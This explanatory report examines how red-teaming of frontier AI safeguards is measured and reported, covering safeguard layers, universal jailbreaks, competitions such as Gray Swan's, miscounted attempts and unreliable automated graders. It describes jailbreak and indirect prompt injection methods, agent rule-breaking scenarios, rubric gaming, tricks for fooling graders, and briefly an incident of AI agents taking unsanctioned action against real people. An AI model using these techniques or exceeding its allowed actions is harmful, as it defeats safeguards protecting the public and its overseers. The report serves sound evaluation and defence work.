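# Measuring how well frontier AI safeguards resist red-teaming, and how test coverage is reported

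## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the bodies that test them

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, contain a lot of knowledge that could be used to cause harm. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, these models were beating PhD-level experts by 2025 on the institute's private set of open-ended biology questions. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to keep a model from helping with harmful requests, such as how to make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. In red-teaming, other people attack these safeguards to find weaknesses before criminals do. A red-team campaign is one organised effort to do this, by people or programs, within a set time or budget.

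Developers, government institutes, nonprofit groups and competition organisers all run red-teaming campaigns. Many publish the number of models attacked, attempts made, attack types tried and jailbreaks found. How much these figures show about a model's defences depends on what the testers attacked, what access they had and what they counted as a jailbreak.

### The layers of a safeguard stack

A harmful request to a commercial AI service has to get past several defences, together called the safeguard stack. The innermost is the model's own behaviour, which developers shape through refusal training, teaching the model to decline certain requests. OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason explicitly about its rules before it answers.

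Classifiers run outside the model. An input classifier screens what the user sends, an output classifier screens what the model writes, and either can block the exchange. Anthropic deployed a system of this type, Constitutional Classifiers, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed a layered set of defences with ChatGPT Agent that July (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A developer can also monitor the model's reasoning, which users normally do not see. Timm and colleagues recommend this because the reasoning can reveal a harmful answer before it appears, even when the final text is in a form that a filter would miss. A related kind of monitor reads the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes, instead of the text.

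The outer layers act on people more than on messages. A company can watch an account over time and ban its owner, pay outsiders to report ways round its defences and then close them, and sort its customers into access tiers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company offers one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everybody, while organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos.

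Some requests face more layers of safeguards than others. A classifier built to catch biological misuse does not block other harms, and on one model AISI's testers needed about five hours to get past the defences on biology but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Stricter safeguards can also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, explains that the company chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless work. A model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless, so a robustness figure means little without an estimate of how much legitimate work the same settings block.

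An outside test measures the combined effect of these layers. A tester with an ordinary account, using either the chat window or the programming interface (API) that businesses use, sends a message and gets back an answer, a refusal or an error. Refusal training, classifiers and any monitors on reasoning or activations can all affect that result, and the tester usually cannot tell which of them stopped an attack. A good result may therefore rest on several sound layers or on only one.

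Red-teaming can only partly test account bans, because a test that scores each response separately counts an attack as a success even if the developer would have closed the account the next day. Red-teaming from a public account can't test access tiers at all. A public account gets Fable, and attacks on Fable reveal little about the looser safeguards on Mythos or about how well Anthropic vets the people it gives access to.

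All this concerns models that run on the developer's own servers. Anybody can download an open-weight model, switch off its monitors and cheaply strip out its refusal training, and the developer cannot patch a weakness after release. UK AISI found much less progress in defending such models.

### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Testers distinguish the harmful request, called the attacker goal, from the technique used to get it answered. A tester can use one technique for many attacker goals, or try many techniques for the same goal.

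Jailbreaks vary in how many harmful requests they work on. A technique that gets one harmful question answered but fails on the next fifty is still a jailbreak, though a weak one. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley, California, calls it a "reusable key" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and sets the threshold at more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. Other testers use different thresholds.

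Testers care about universal jailbreaks because serious misuse takes many steps. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of an AISI red team, Davies describes them as jailbreaks that let a user carry out harmful processes requiring many exchanges with the model, and contrasts them with the one-off case where a model says something toxic.

Suppose a project needs twenty correct answers, and a jailbreak technique works on each request with a fixed probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 95%, the attacker's chance of getting all twenty without repeating a request is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If it is 50%, the chance is 0.5^20, or about one in a million.

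Attackers can retry failed requests, which narrows the gap between techniques. Getting twenty answers takes about 21 requests on average (20/0.95) with a technique that succeeds 95% of the time, and 40 with one that succeeds 50% of the time. At 5% it takes 400 requests, of which 380 fail, and each failure gives the developer another chance to notice the account. This calculation also overstates how well the weaker techniques work, because it assumes that repeated attempts always succeed eventually. A real technique may fail every time on one particular step, and the whole project may fail without that step. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can recognise a correct answer, which a novice often cannot.

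"No universal jailbreak found" is a weaker claim than "no jailbreak found", because it can be true of a model that still answers a fair number of harmful questions.

### Could the model help, and will it?

A capability test measures whether a model could help with something dangerous. Testers run it with the defences weakened or off, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. For example, UK AISI gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters in its cyber evaluations, according to its *Incident Report* on a 2026 test in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A safeguard test measures whether the model will help even with the defences on. Developers' own procedures make the same distinction. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies,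 describes an assessment of capabilities and an assessment of mitigations, and outside testers can support either.

Neither result can substitute for the other. If a model can't provide useful information about pathogens, its failure to refuse questions about them does little damage. Anthropic, by contrast, judged in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1 is the same model, so whether the general public can use that ability depends on the safeguards.

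AISI found little sign that more capable models are harder to trick. When it compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large improvements to companies' targeted investment in separate classifiers and additional training.

The two kinds of test overlap on the awkward question of whether a jailbroken model's answers are any good. FAR.AI graded answers on whether they were specific, actionable and relevant to the attacker's goal, but did not directly check their accuracy. AISI has gone further and reports that its universal jailbreaks produce answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

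### Who does the testing

Developers test first and have the most access. Their staff can attack a model before release and switch off safeguards one layer at a time to see which layers caught an attack. The developer pays for the work and decides how much of it to publish. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This is a clean result, meaning a test in which nobody observed a safeguard failure of the kind in question, but it does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

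Government institutes are publicly funded and get privileged access by agreement. UK AISI described its safeguard work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025 as "ongoing voluntary collaborations", and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that also covers safeguard testing. Its red team looks for attacks, reports them to the company and works with it to fix them. Davies cites ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as examples. This puts the institute in a better position than an outsider, but the access depends on the companies' continued consent. In December 2025 the institute reported universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and in February 2026 it published an automated technique that generates them against the best-defended systems.

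Independent testers don't need a developer's invitation. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI attacked publicly available models from four companies through their APIs. It found numerous universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of testing is realistic because the testers have the same access as a paying customer, as do most attackers. But they cannot inspect the safeguards to learn why an attack failed.

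The independence of outside evaluators is disputed. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, have substantial ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and staff who move between the two. Bak-Coleman adds that the Forum's rules cannot address the incentive created by future access, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Testing through a public API removes most of that incentive but does not address the influence of donors or job offers.

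Open competitions and bounties pay outsiders to find ways around models' safeguards. The best-known organiser is Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh whose public platform, the Arena, offers prizes for getting models to violate their rules. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 for a contest that opened in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contestants on the public Arena always face models with their safeguards on, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes the evaluations as anonymous. In private arenas, vetted testers who have signed non-disclosure agreements sometimes attack models without safeguards. Governments also use these competitions. AISI ran a month-long challenge with Gray Swan in spring 2025, and the company withheld the models' names from contestants during the challenge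 (Gray Swan, 2025). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also partnered with Gray Swan, as it describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

Prize money attracts a variety of attackers that no in-house team could match. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. But Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to do the work as the targets have become more technical. Some of the prize money comes from companies whose models Gray Swan tests, and Gray Swan helps several of them stress-test models before release.

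The October contest tested indirect prompt injection, which is related to jailbreaking but distinct from it. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, rather than the user, who hides instructions in a web page or forum post, hoping that someone else's AI agent will read and obey them. Gray Swan's competitions collect both kinds of attack, so an overall total from the Arena includes more than users' attempts at misuse.

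### What a clean result leaves open

By the end of 2025, AISI had broken every system it tried. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two leading models, but wrote that this "is not a certificate of safety." Better defences may explain part of the difference, since the models were newer, but the attacks also differed. Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, which are fixed in advance. They left adaptive attacks, which an attacker repeatedly revises based on the target's responses, for a later edition. AISI's automated technique is one of these adaptive attacks.

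When testers find no universal jailbreak, they tend to publish that result with the number of models, attempts and attack types. For the two strongest models in FAR.AI's tests, the figures were 1,500 attack variants, built from 67 techniques, across five domains of harm. A report in this form could describe either a cursory test or one that would have exhausted a determined attacker, so it is unclear what readers can learn from it about the safeguards.

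## Counting models, runs and attempts

Red-team results usually include the number of models attacked, attempts made and successful attempts, which testers often call breaks. None of these counts has a standard unit. One group counts a single message as an attempt and another counts a whole conversation, so their totals may not be comparable.

### What counts as one model

A name such as Claude or GPT-5 can mean a family of models, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet is one version within a family. Developers often let customers choose how much a version reasons before it answers, and may also run filters around it. A tester who attacks one version at two reasoning settings can report testing one model or two.

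Gray Swan reported 22 models in the month-long challenge it ran with UK AISI in spring 2025, but its results table lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet both with and without extended reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of reasoning. If each pair counts once, the total falls to 20. It could fall further, because Gray Swan kept seven of the entries anonymous and some of those may also be different settings of the same version. The models came from eight developers, according to the list in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the research paper on the challenge.

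Listing a model separately for each setting makes sense when the setting affects the result. Attackers broke Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 1.47% of chats with extended reasoning and 1.61% without it. For o3-mini, the rate was higher with more reasoning (4.75%) than with less (4.23%). These differences are small but run in opposite directions, so a tester could not have predicted one setting's result from the other's.

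Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a later Gray Swan competition with 13 models from nine developers. The organisers disabled reasoning on all but three of the models, to keep the comparison fair to models that lack it, and asked vendors to turn off any filters they normally apply. The paper's attack success rate of 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 therefore describes a version without extended reasoning or outer filters, which differs from what many customers use. Three of the models cannot process images, so they were tested on 29 scenarios instead of 37.

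Some testers avoid the ambiguity by counting configurations. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, a benchmark of hacking ability, gives its total as "31 configurations" and lists the reasoning setting next to each model's name. Developers' documents may group models differently from a leaderboard. For example, OpenAI published its safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), while Gray Swan ranks Terra as a separate model.

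A count of models studied may also include some whose safeguards were not tested. UK AISI wrote in its trends report that it had studied "more than 30 frontier systems" in two years. That work covered six areas, including safeguards, and AISI did not use every method in every area, so the figure does not show that it tested the safeguards of all of them. To interpret AISI's finding that it broke every system it tested, readers need the number of systems whose safeguards it attacked, which may be well below 30.

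A count of tested models can also include some that were tested only for capability. For example, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a simulated computer network.

The same test shows why runs need a definition. A run is one try at a task from start to finish, and AISI reports that the two models succeeded in every *completed* run, which excludes any that stopped early. Repetition can also inflate a total. For the trends report, AISI normally repeated each task ten times per model, so 50 tasks would produce 500 runs per model.

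### Messages, conversations and people

In early December 2026, Gray Swan's tracker listed 19 challenges, 147 models and 8.5 million conversations across all its public competitions since September 2024. The same page also listed 4,508 red teamers (1,179 with at least one break), 5.7 million attempts, 157,308 breaks and 26 models. Gray Swan defines an attempt here as a user message.

The 5.7 million messages are listed under the newest challenge, Hazard Hunt November '26, which ran from 16 to 27 November. They cannot cover all 19 challenges, because those account for 8.5 million conversations, each with at least one user message. The 26 models are also far fewer than 147. The message, break and red-teamer counts therefore almost certainly describe Hazard Hunt alone, so dividing 157,308 breaks by 8.5 million conversations would mix a count from one challenge with a total from all 19.

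In Hazard Hunt, the success rate was about 2.8% per message (157,308 of 5.7 million) and about 26% per person (1,179 of 4,508). The rate per person is higher because a person counts as successful after a single break, however many messages failed before it. Each red teamer sent an average of 1,264 messages.

With that many messages per person, the gap should arguably be much wider. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 1,264 would have less than a one in a trillion chance of failing every time. Eleven messages would be enough for a 26% chance of at least one break, yet nearly three-quarters of the participants never got one.

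This is probably because effort and skill were very uneven. Many people may have sent a handful of messages and left, while a few sent enormous numbers, perhaps with the help of software, since the average was more than 100 messages per person per day. The 1,179 people with at least one break averaged 133 breaks each.

The results of the 2025 challenge were similarly lopsided. Its ten best performers, out of almost 2,000 participants, together had 8,955 unique breaks, or at least 14% of all breaks. The top five each had 924, probably because they had broken every model in every scenario (44 scenarios times 21 models is 924).

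Both Hazard Hunt rates combine results from several models, so neither describes any particular one. The 26% includes everybody who broke at least one model. Some models were much easier to break than others, with rates per message ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at the lowest rate, Terra would have been broken roughly 650 times if it received an equal share of the messages, about 220,000.

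Reported totals for people vary as much as those for attempts. In mid-2026, Gray Swan advertised "23,000+ adversarial researchers" on its home page, while Kahn reported a community of about 15,000, measured by participation in the Arena's Discord channel. Both figures are several times the number who took part in Hazard Hunt. Gray Swan's home page also listed "over three million attack attempts", compared with 8.5 million conversations on the tracker six months later. The difference could be due to growth, different units or an out-of-date web page.

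### Chats, submissions and attacker goals

Dziemian and colleagues define their units more carefully than most. In their competition, a chat, which they also call an attempt, is one try at an attack on one model in one scenario. After seeing how the AI agent responds, the participant can make a submission, which is a request for the automated graders to judge the attack. After removing exact duplicates, the researchers had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes from 464 people.

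The success rate is 3.2% per chat but 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues use chats as the denominator, which seems the better choice because participants could discard their worst chats before submitting. However, this counts about 204,000 chats as failures although no grader looked at them. Some of those may have been successes that participants missed or didn't bother to submit.

The same models look much less robust when results are counted by attacker goal instead of by chat. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 chats with Claude Opus 4.5, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios, or 35%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in 8.5% of chats and at least once in every scenario. The rate per chat mostly reflects how much work the attacks took, while the rate per goal shows how many of the harmful actions attackers eventually achieved. A developer that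 published only the 0.5% rate per chat would leave out the more worrying result.

### How a total changes in the retelling

Raconteur, a business publication, reported that AISI had evaluated 22 anonymised models in 1.8 million attempts and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. These figures come from the spring 2025 challenge, which Gray Swan ran. Members of the public attacked the models, and AISI was the main sponsor and helped judge the results. But Raconteur presents the figures alongside AISI's detailed evaluations of two named models, as though AISI's staff had done all the work.

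"62,000 harmful behaviours" is a more important error, because the competition had 44 target behaviours, each in its own scenario, and participants produced them about 62,000 times. Participants attacked AI agents that had simulated tools and written rules, and an attack succeeded if the agent broke its rules. In one scenario, the attacker had to get another patient's records from an agent acting as a medical clerk. In another, the attacker had to make a pharmaceutical sales agent sell insulin at ten times the legal price.

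Some scenarios involved prohibited content such as malicious code, which is closer to the misuse that safeguards are meant to prevent. Others tested whether an agent obeyed its operator, and many attacks were indirect prompt injections. The 62,000 is a count of rule violations by agents, and only some of those are jailbreaks.

Even in the original paper, Zou and colleagues describe the 1.8 million variously as attempts, attacks and adversarial prompts. Gray Swan's results table counts 1,797,957 chats. A chat can contain several prompts, so the number of prompts was probably higher.

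The paper's success rates need similar care, because several figures from the same campaign could each be reported as "the success rate". Dividing all the breaks in the table by all the chats gives 3.5%, but Zou and colleagues report an overall average of 12.7%. They may have averaged across scenarios, which would give a rarely attempted scenario the same weight as a popular one, or they may have used a different denominator. They then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks most models did so in nearly all of them. In the original challenge, every model failed at least once in every scenario, a rate of 100%.

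Some retellings of these counts are accurate. CAISI, which helped to analyse the later competition, describes it as having "more than 250,000 attack attempts from over 400 participants". CAISI rounds down from 271,588 attempts and 464 participants, but it keeps the units and doesn't claim the attacks as its own.

A competition's name can also be ambiguous. Dziemian and colleagues studied the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Arena, which has since become a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. A total from the IPI Arena is therefore incomplete unless the round is given, particularly because the organisers planned to use new scenarios and newer models each time.

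### Repeated and related attempts

Two attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. Red-team attempts are often related, so a million of them may provide much less information than a million independent attempts would.

Each message in a conversation builds on the ones before it. Suppose testers hold 100 conversations of ten messages each, and 20 of the conversations end in a break. The success rate is 20% per conversation but only 2% per message. Many of the other 980 messages were not failed attacks, because they only set up a later one.

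Testers may also send the same prompt many times to see how reliably it works, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. But sending a useless prompt 1,000 times adds 1,000 failed attempts to the total while testing only one attack.

Trying each prompt once has the opposite weakness, because an attack that works half the time has an even chance of being recorded as a failure. Dziemian and colleagues graded each attack once per model. When they replayed successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

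Many people can send essentially the same attack. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies aimed at the same model and scenario, but counted a copy with one changed character as new. They then looked for near-copies in a sample of 2,679 successful attacks. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one person, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These successes are real, but they are closer to one discovery than to 63. Three more groups, of 18, 11 and 6 attacks, also had a single author each. A fifth group had 19 similar attacks from nine people, perhaps because they all knew the same trick.

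Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to have similar weaknesses. Testing both therefore gives less than twice the information of testing one. They also warn that late entry may have inflated the attack success rate against OpenAI's o3, which joined the 2025 challenge when participants already had attacks that worked on other models.

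All this makes results from a large number of attempts look more precise than they are. For agents using software tools, Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval (a range meant to express statistical uncertainty) of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow would require about 90,000 independent attempts. But the competition had only 464 participants, most models faced just 130 to 160 of them, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. With different participants, the rate could easily have fallen outside that range. Statisticians can correct for this only if they know which attempts came from the same person, conversation or attack.

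### The unit to state with each total

Readers can interpret a total only if testers publish its unit and a few details about how they counted.

| Total | Unit to state | Details that affect the number |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A version at a given reasoning setting, with filters on or off | Which of them had a safeguard test, and whether all faced the same scenarios |
| Runs | One try at one task, from start to finish | The number of different tasks, and whether unfinished runs count |
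| Attempts | A message, a conversation or a graded submission | The challenge and round, and how testers treated duplicates |
| Breaks | One graded success on one model for one attacker goal | The number of different goals and different attacks among them |
| People | Those who attacked the models in this campaign | How many had a break, and how many attempts came from the busiest few |

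## Deciding when a safeguard has failed

Before testers can count safeguard failures, they have to decide what a failure is. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the model and on how testers attack it, which responses they sample and how they score them. A stricter or looser scoring rule changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

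Most red-teaming campaigns produce more responses than people can read, so testers usually rely on an automated grader, often another AI model. The rule for what counts as a failure may not match the harm testers care about, or the grader may apply it badly.

### Compliance, content and accuracy

The loosest common rule is compliance, under which a safeguard fails whenever the model goes along with a request that its developer's policy forbids. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a study of automated graders by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), human labellers scored responses from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Responses scoring 3 or higher counted as harmful, including partial answers with heavy caveats. Malicious code that would not run also counted, because the labellers were judging the model's willingness, not its competence.

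Compliance is a reasonable test of whether a model follows its policy, but it can overstate the danger because it does not capture whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. UK AISI gives this warning about its own comparison of how long experts needed to break two models, which used compliance as the test.

A stricter rule checks the response against a rubric, a list of the harmful details that a good answer would contain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used rubrics in a bounty programme for an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. They put ten forbidden questions to a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse, and listed the key information in its answers. An AI grader then scored the responses that participants obtained against the list. A response counted as a jailbreak if it earned at least half the average score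 of the helpful-only answers.

The results depended heavily on setting the threshold at half. Nine of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered more than six of the ten questions when half the detail of a helpful-only answer was enough. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as the helpful-only answer, no report answered more than five. For a later automated test on chemical weapons, they required only a quarter of the topics but added other conditions, such as a check that the response answered the original question.

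A rubric can also give a high score to an attack that did little to defeat the safeguards. The most successful participants mostly reworded the questions until they looked harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to mention many items on the rubric. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these participants had exploited the grading more than the safeguards. When the researchers replayed a sample of the programme's queries on a helpful-only model, only about 16% counted as successes, probably because so many participants had changed the meaning of the questions. The success rate with both classifiers running was 0.5%, which is a smaller reduction from 16% than from the 100% that a reader might assume for an undefended model.

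Under UK AISI's rule, a universal jailbreak must produce answers with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. The rule tests accuracy because a jailbreak can make a model more willing to answer but less competent. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss indirectly, by jailbreaking models trained to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as biology and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to check. The attacks often reduced the models' usefulness.

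FAR.AI's report cites *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the jailbreak tax vanishes as models become more capable. If so, the compliance and accuracy rules should increasingly agree about the strongest models. But applying the accuracy rule directly requires access to a comparable model without safeguards, which most outsiders lack.

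Suppose a jailbroken model answers a chemistry question at length, covers 60% of the rubric and gets one essential step wrong. The safeguard has failed under the compliance rule and under a 50% rubric threshold. A jailbreak that regularly produced such answers would not meet AISI's rule.

Testers also disagree about how many requests a jailbreak must work on before they call it universal.

| Tester | Requests it must work on | What the answers must be like |
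|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | The "vast majority" in a domain, tested with ten questions | At least half as detailed as a helpful-only answer, for the bounty |
| Timm and colleagues | 75% of 72 attacker goals in a domain | Compliant, relevant and containing half of the rubric |
| UK AISI | A range of malicious requests | Nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards |

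### FAR.AI's graders

For FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, Timm and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to give each response three scores between 0 and 1. The scores measured compliance (how helpfully the response met the harmful request), relevance to the attacker's goal, and how much of the rubric the response covered. A response counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for rubric coverage.

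The rubric threshold is lower because the rubrics list more harmful details than a single answer would need. Timm and colleagues compiled the rubrics from answers by a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a response that took a different but workable route could score badly.

To check the graders, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. They were experts in red-teaming but not in weapons or cyberattacks, so they did not check whether answers were correct. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample and mostly agreed (Cohen's κ = 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

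The graders matched the human labels on 89.0% of the responses. They wrongly flagged 8 of the 354 responses that were not jailbreaks (2.3%) and missed 58 of the 246 that were (23.6%). The miss rate ranged from 11% in cybersecurity to 33% in biology, where the graders missed 20 of 60.

These figures come from a second round of labelling. In the first, the graders and labellers agreed on only 86.0% of responses and disagreed on the other 84. Reviewers then relabelled those 84 without seeing the earlier verdicts, and sided with the graders on 18. Nobody relabelled the 516 responses on which graders and labellers had agreed, though both could have been wrong, so the review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

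The second round also gave no evidence about how often the graders miss jailbreaks of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, which did best in FAR.AI's tests. The graders had missed five GPT-5.5 responses that labellers initially marked as jailbreaks, but the reviewers reclassified all five. That left no confirmed jailbreaks among 100 responses from GPT-5.5 and 100 from Claude Opus 4.7.

The 23.6% also depends on how Timm and colleagues chose the sample. All 246 confirmed jailbreaks came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the researchers deliberately picked similar numbers of flagged and unflagged responses from those models, based on the graders' decisions. About 97% of the flagged responses (188 of 194) and 28% of the unflagged ones (58 of 206) were real jailbreaks.

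If those two percentages held in a full test of 1,000 responses and the graders flagged only 20% of them, the graders would catch 194 jailbreaks and miss about 225, a miss rate of 54%. If they flagged 75%, the miss rate would be about 9%. The true figure for FAR.AI's whole test could be well above or below the published one.

### How grader errors hide or create jailbreaks

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a grader's errors on the average result:

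measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

Suppose a jailbreak works on 90% of attacker goals, and FAR.AI's graders make errors at their published rates, catching 76.4% of real successes and wrongly flagging 2.3% of failures as successes. The measured success rate would then average 0.764 × 0.9 + 0.023 × 0.1, or about 69%. This jailbreak would usually miss FAR.AI's 75% threshold, although with 72 goals it would reach 75% by chance about one time in six. A jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of goals for its measured rate to average 75%.

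In biology, the graders missed a third of the real jailbreaks and flagged nothing wrongly, so by the same calculation even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67%. Yet Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3. Luck might explain one or two, but ten suggest that the average miss rate doesn't apply to the strongest jailbreaks.

This would make sense if the graders mostly miss borderline responses. A detailed and fully compliant answer should score well above all three thresholds, while a vague or partial one may fall just below. If the graders caught 90% of a strong jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of goals would have a measured success rate of about 81% and easily pass. Labelling a sample of responses from jailbreaks close to the threshold would show which miss rate is more accurate. Until someone does that, FAR.AI's clean results in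 biology deserve somewhat less confidence than those in cybersecurity.

Other graders flag too many responses as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 responses that one popular grader had flagged as harmful, from attacks on four open-weight models. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful. The researchers did not label responses that the grader had judged safe, so their data can't show how many jailbreaks it missed.

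Some of those attacks made thousands of attempts at one request and kept the response most likely to count as harmful, which gives the grader many chances to be wrong. Even at FAR.AI's false-positive rate of 2.3%, if errors were independent, 100 failed attempts at one goal would have a 90% chance of producing at least one false success.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares four graders on the same 596 responses, about 45% of which people had labelled as harmful. Gao's figures imply an attack success rate of 53% when the grader is a classifier built for the purpose, and 36%, 8% and 3% when it is one of three general-purpose models. The three models were small and open, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a stronger grader might do much better. But a reader who saw only the 3% and the 53% would probably assume that they described very different systems.

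The general-purpose graders were also easy to fool. When Gao added a refusal sentence to the start of otherwise unchanged harmful responses, the graders reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. Real models sometimes apologise and then answer anyway, and FAR.AI told its human labellers to count such responses as jailbreaks if they gave the harmful content.

### Comparing success rates from different tests

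Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound. They treat each rate as an estimate of the probability that a particular kind of attacker, with particular goals and resources, would succeed. Comparing two rates makes sense if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test estimates its probability accurately. They call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

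Tests with different attack budgets often violate the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss work by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for an older one against the same model. Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses per goal with their own method and scored the most promising, but generated only one per goal with the older method. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time, so the gap doesn't show that the new method is better.

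The choice of attacker goals can be just as misleading. Chu and colleagues tested models on 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Answering an acceptable request does no harm but raises the measured attack success rate. Timm and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking each target model whether FAR.AI's goals were harmful. In every domain, the models either rated as harmful or blocked at least 35 of the 36 goals in each set.

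A grader may make different errors on different models, even with identical goals and budgets. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, attacks truly succeed half the time on two models, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. Reporting the grader's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference in errors.

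Changing the grader can reverse which model looks safer. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a jailbreak on two Claude models. A grader based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

These differences also affect what "no universal jailbreak" means. In nine reports from Anthropic's bounty programme, the model answered at least seven of the ten questions at half the detail. Any report that reached eight would have exceeded FAR.AI's 75% threshold, but Sharma and colleagues did not call any of the nine universal. However, many of those answers scored as they did because of weaknesses in the rubric, and might have failed FAR.AI's separate checks for compliance and relevance. It is hard to say which result reflects the stronger defence.

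### Ranking models with one procedure

Testers can remove many of these differences by running the same procedure on every model. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses the same goals, attacks and graders for each one. Timm and colleagues also varied the threshold for a universal jailbreak between 60% and 90%, and the models' ranking by estimated cost to jailbreak did not change. They acknowledge that their graders miss some jailbreaks but argue that this doesn't affect the comparison. The miss rates for Grok 4.3 (23.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) were similar.

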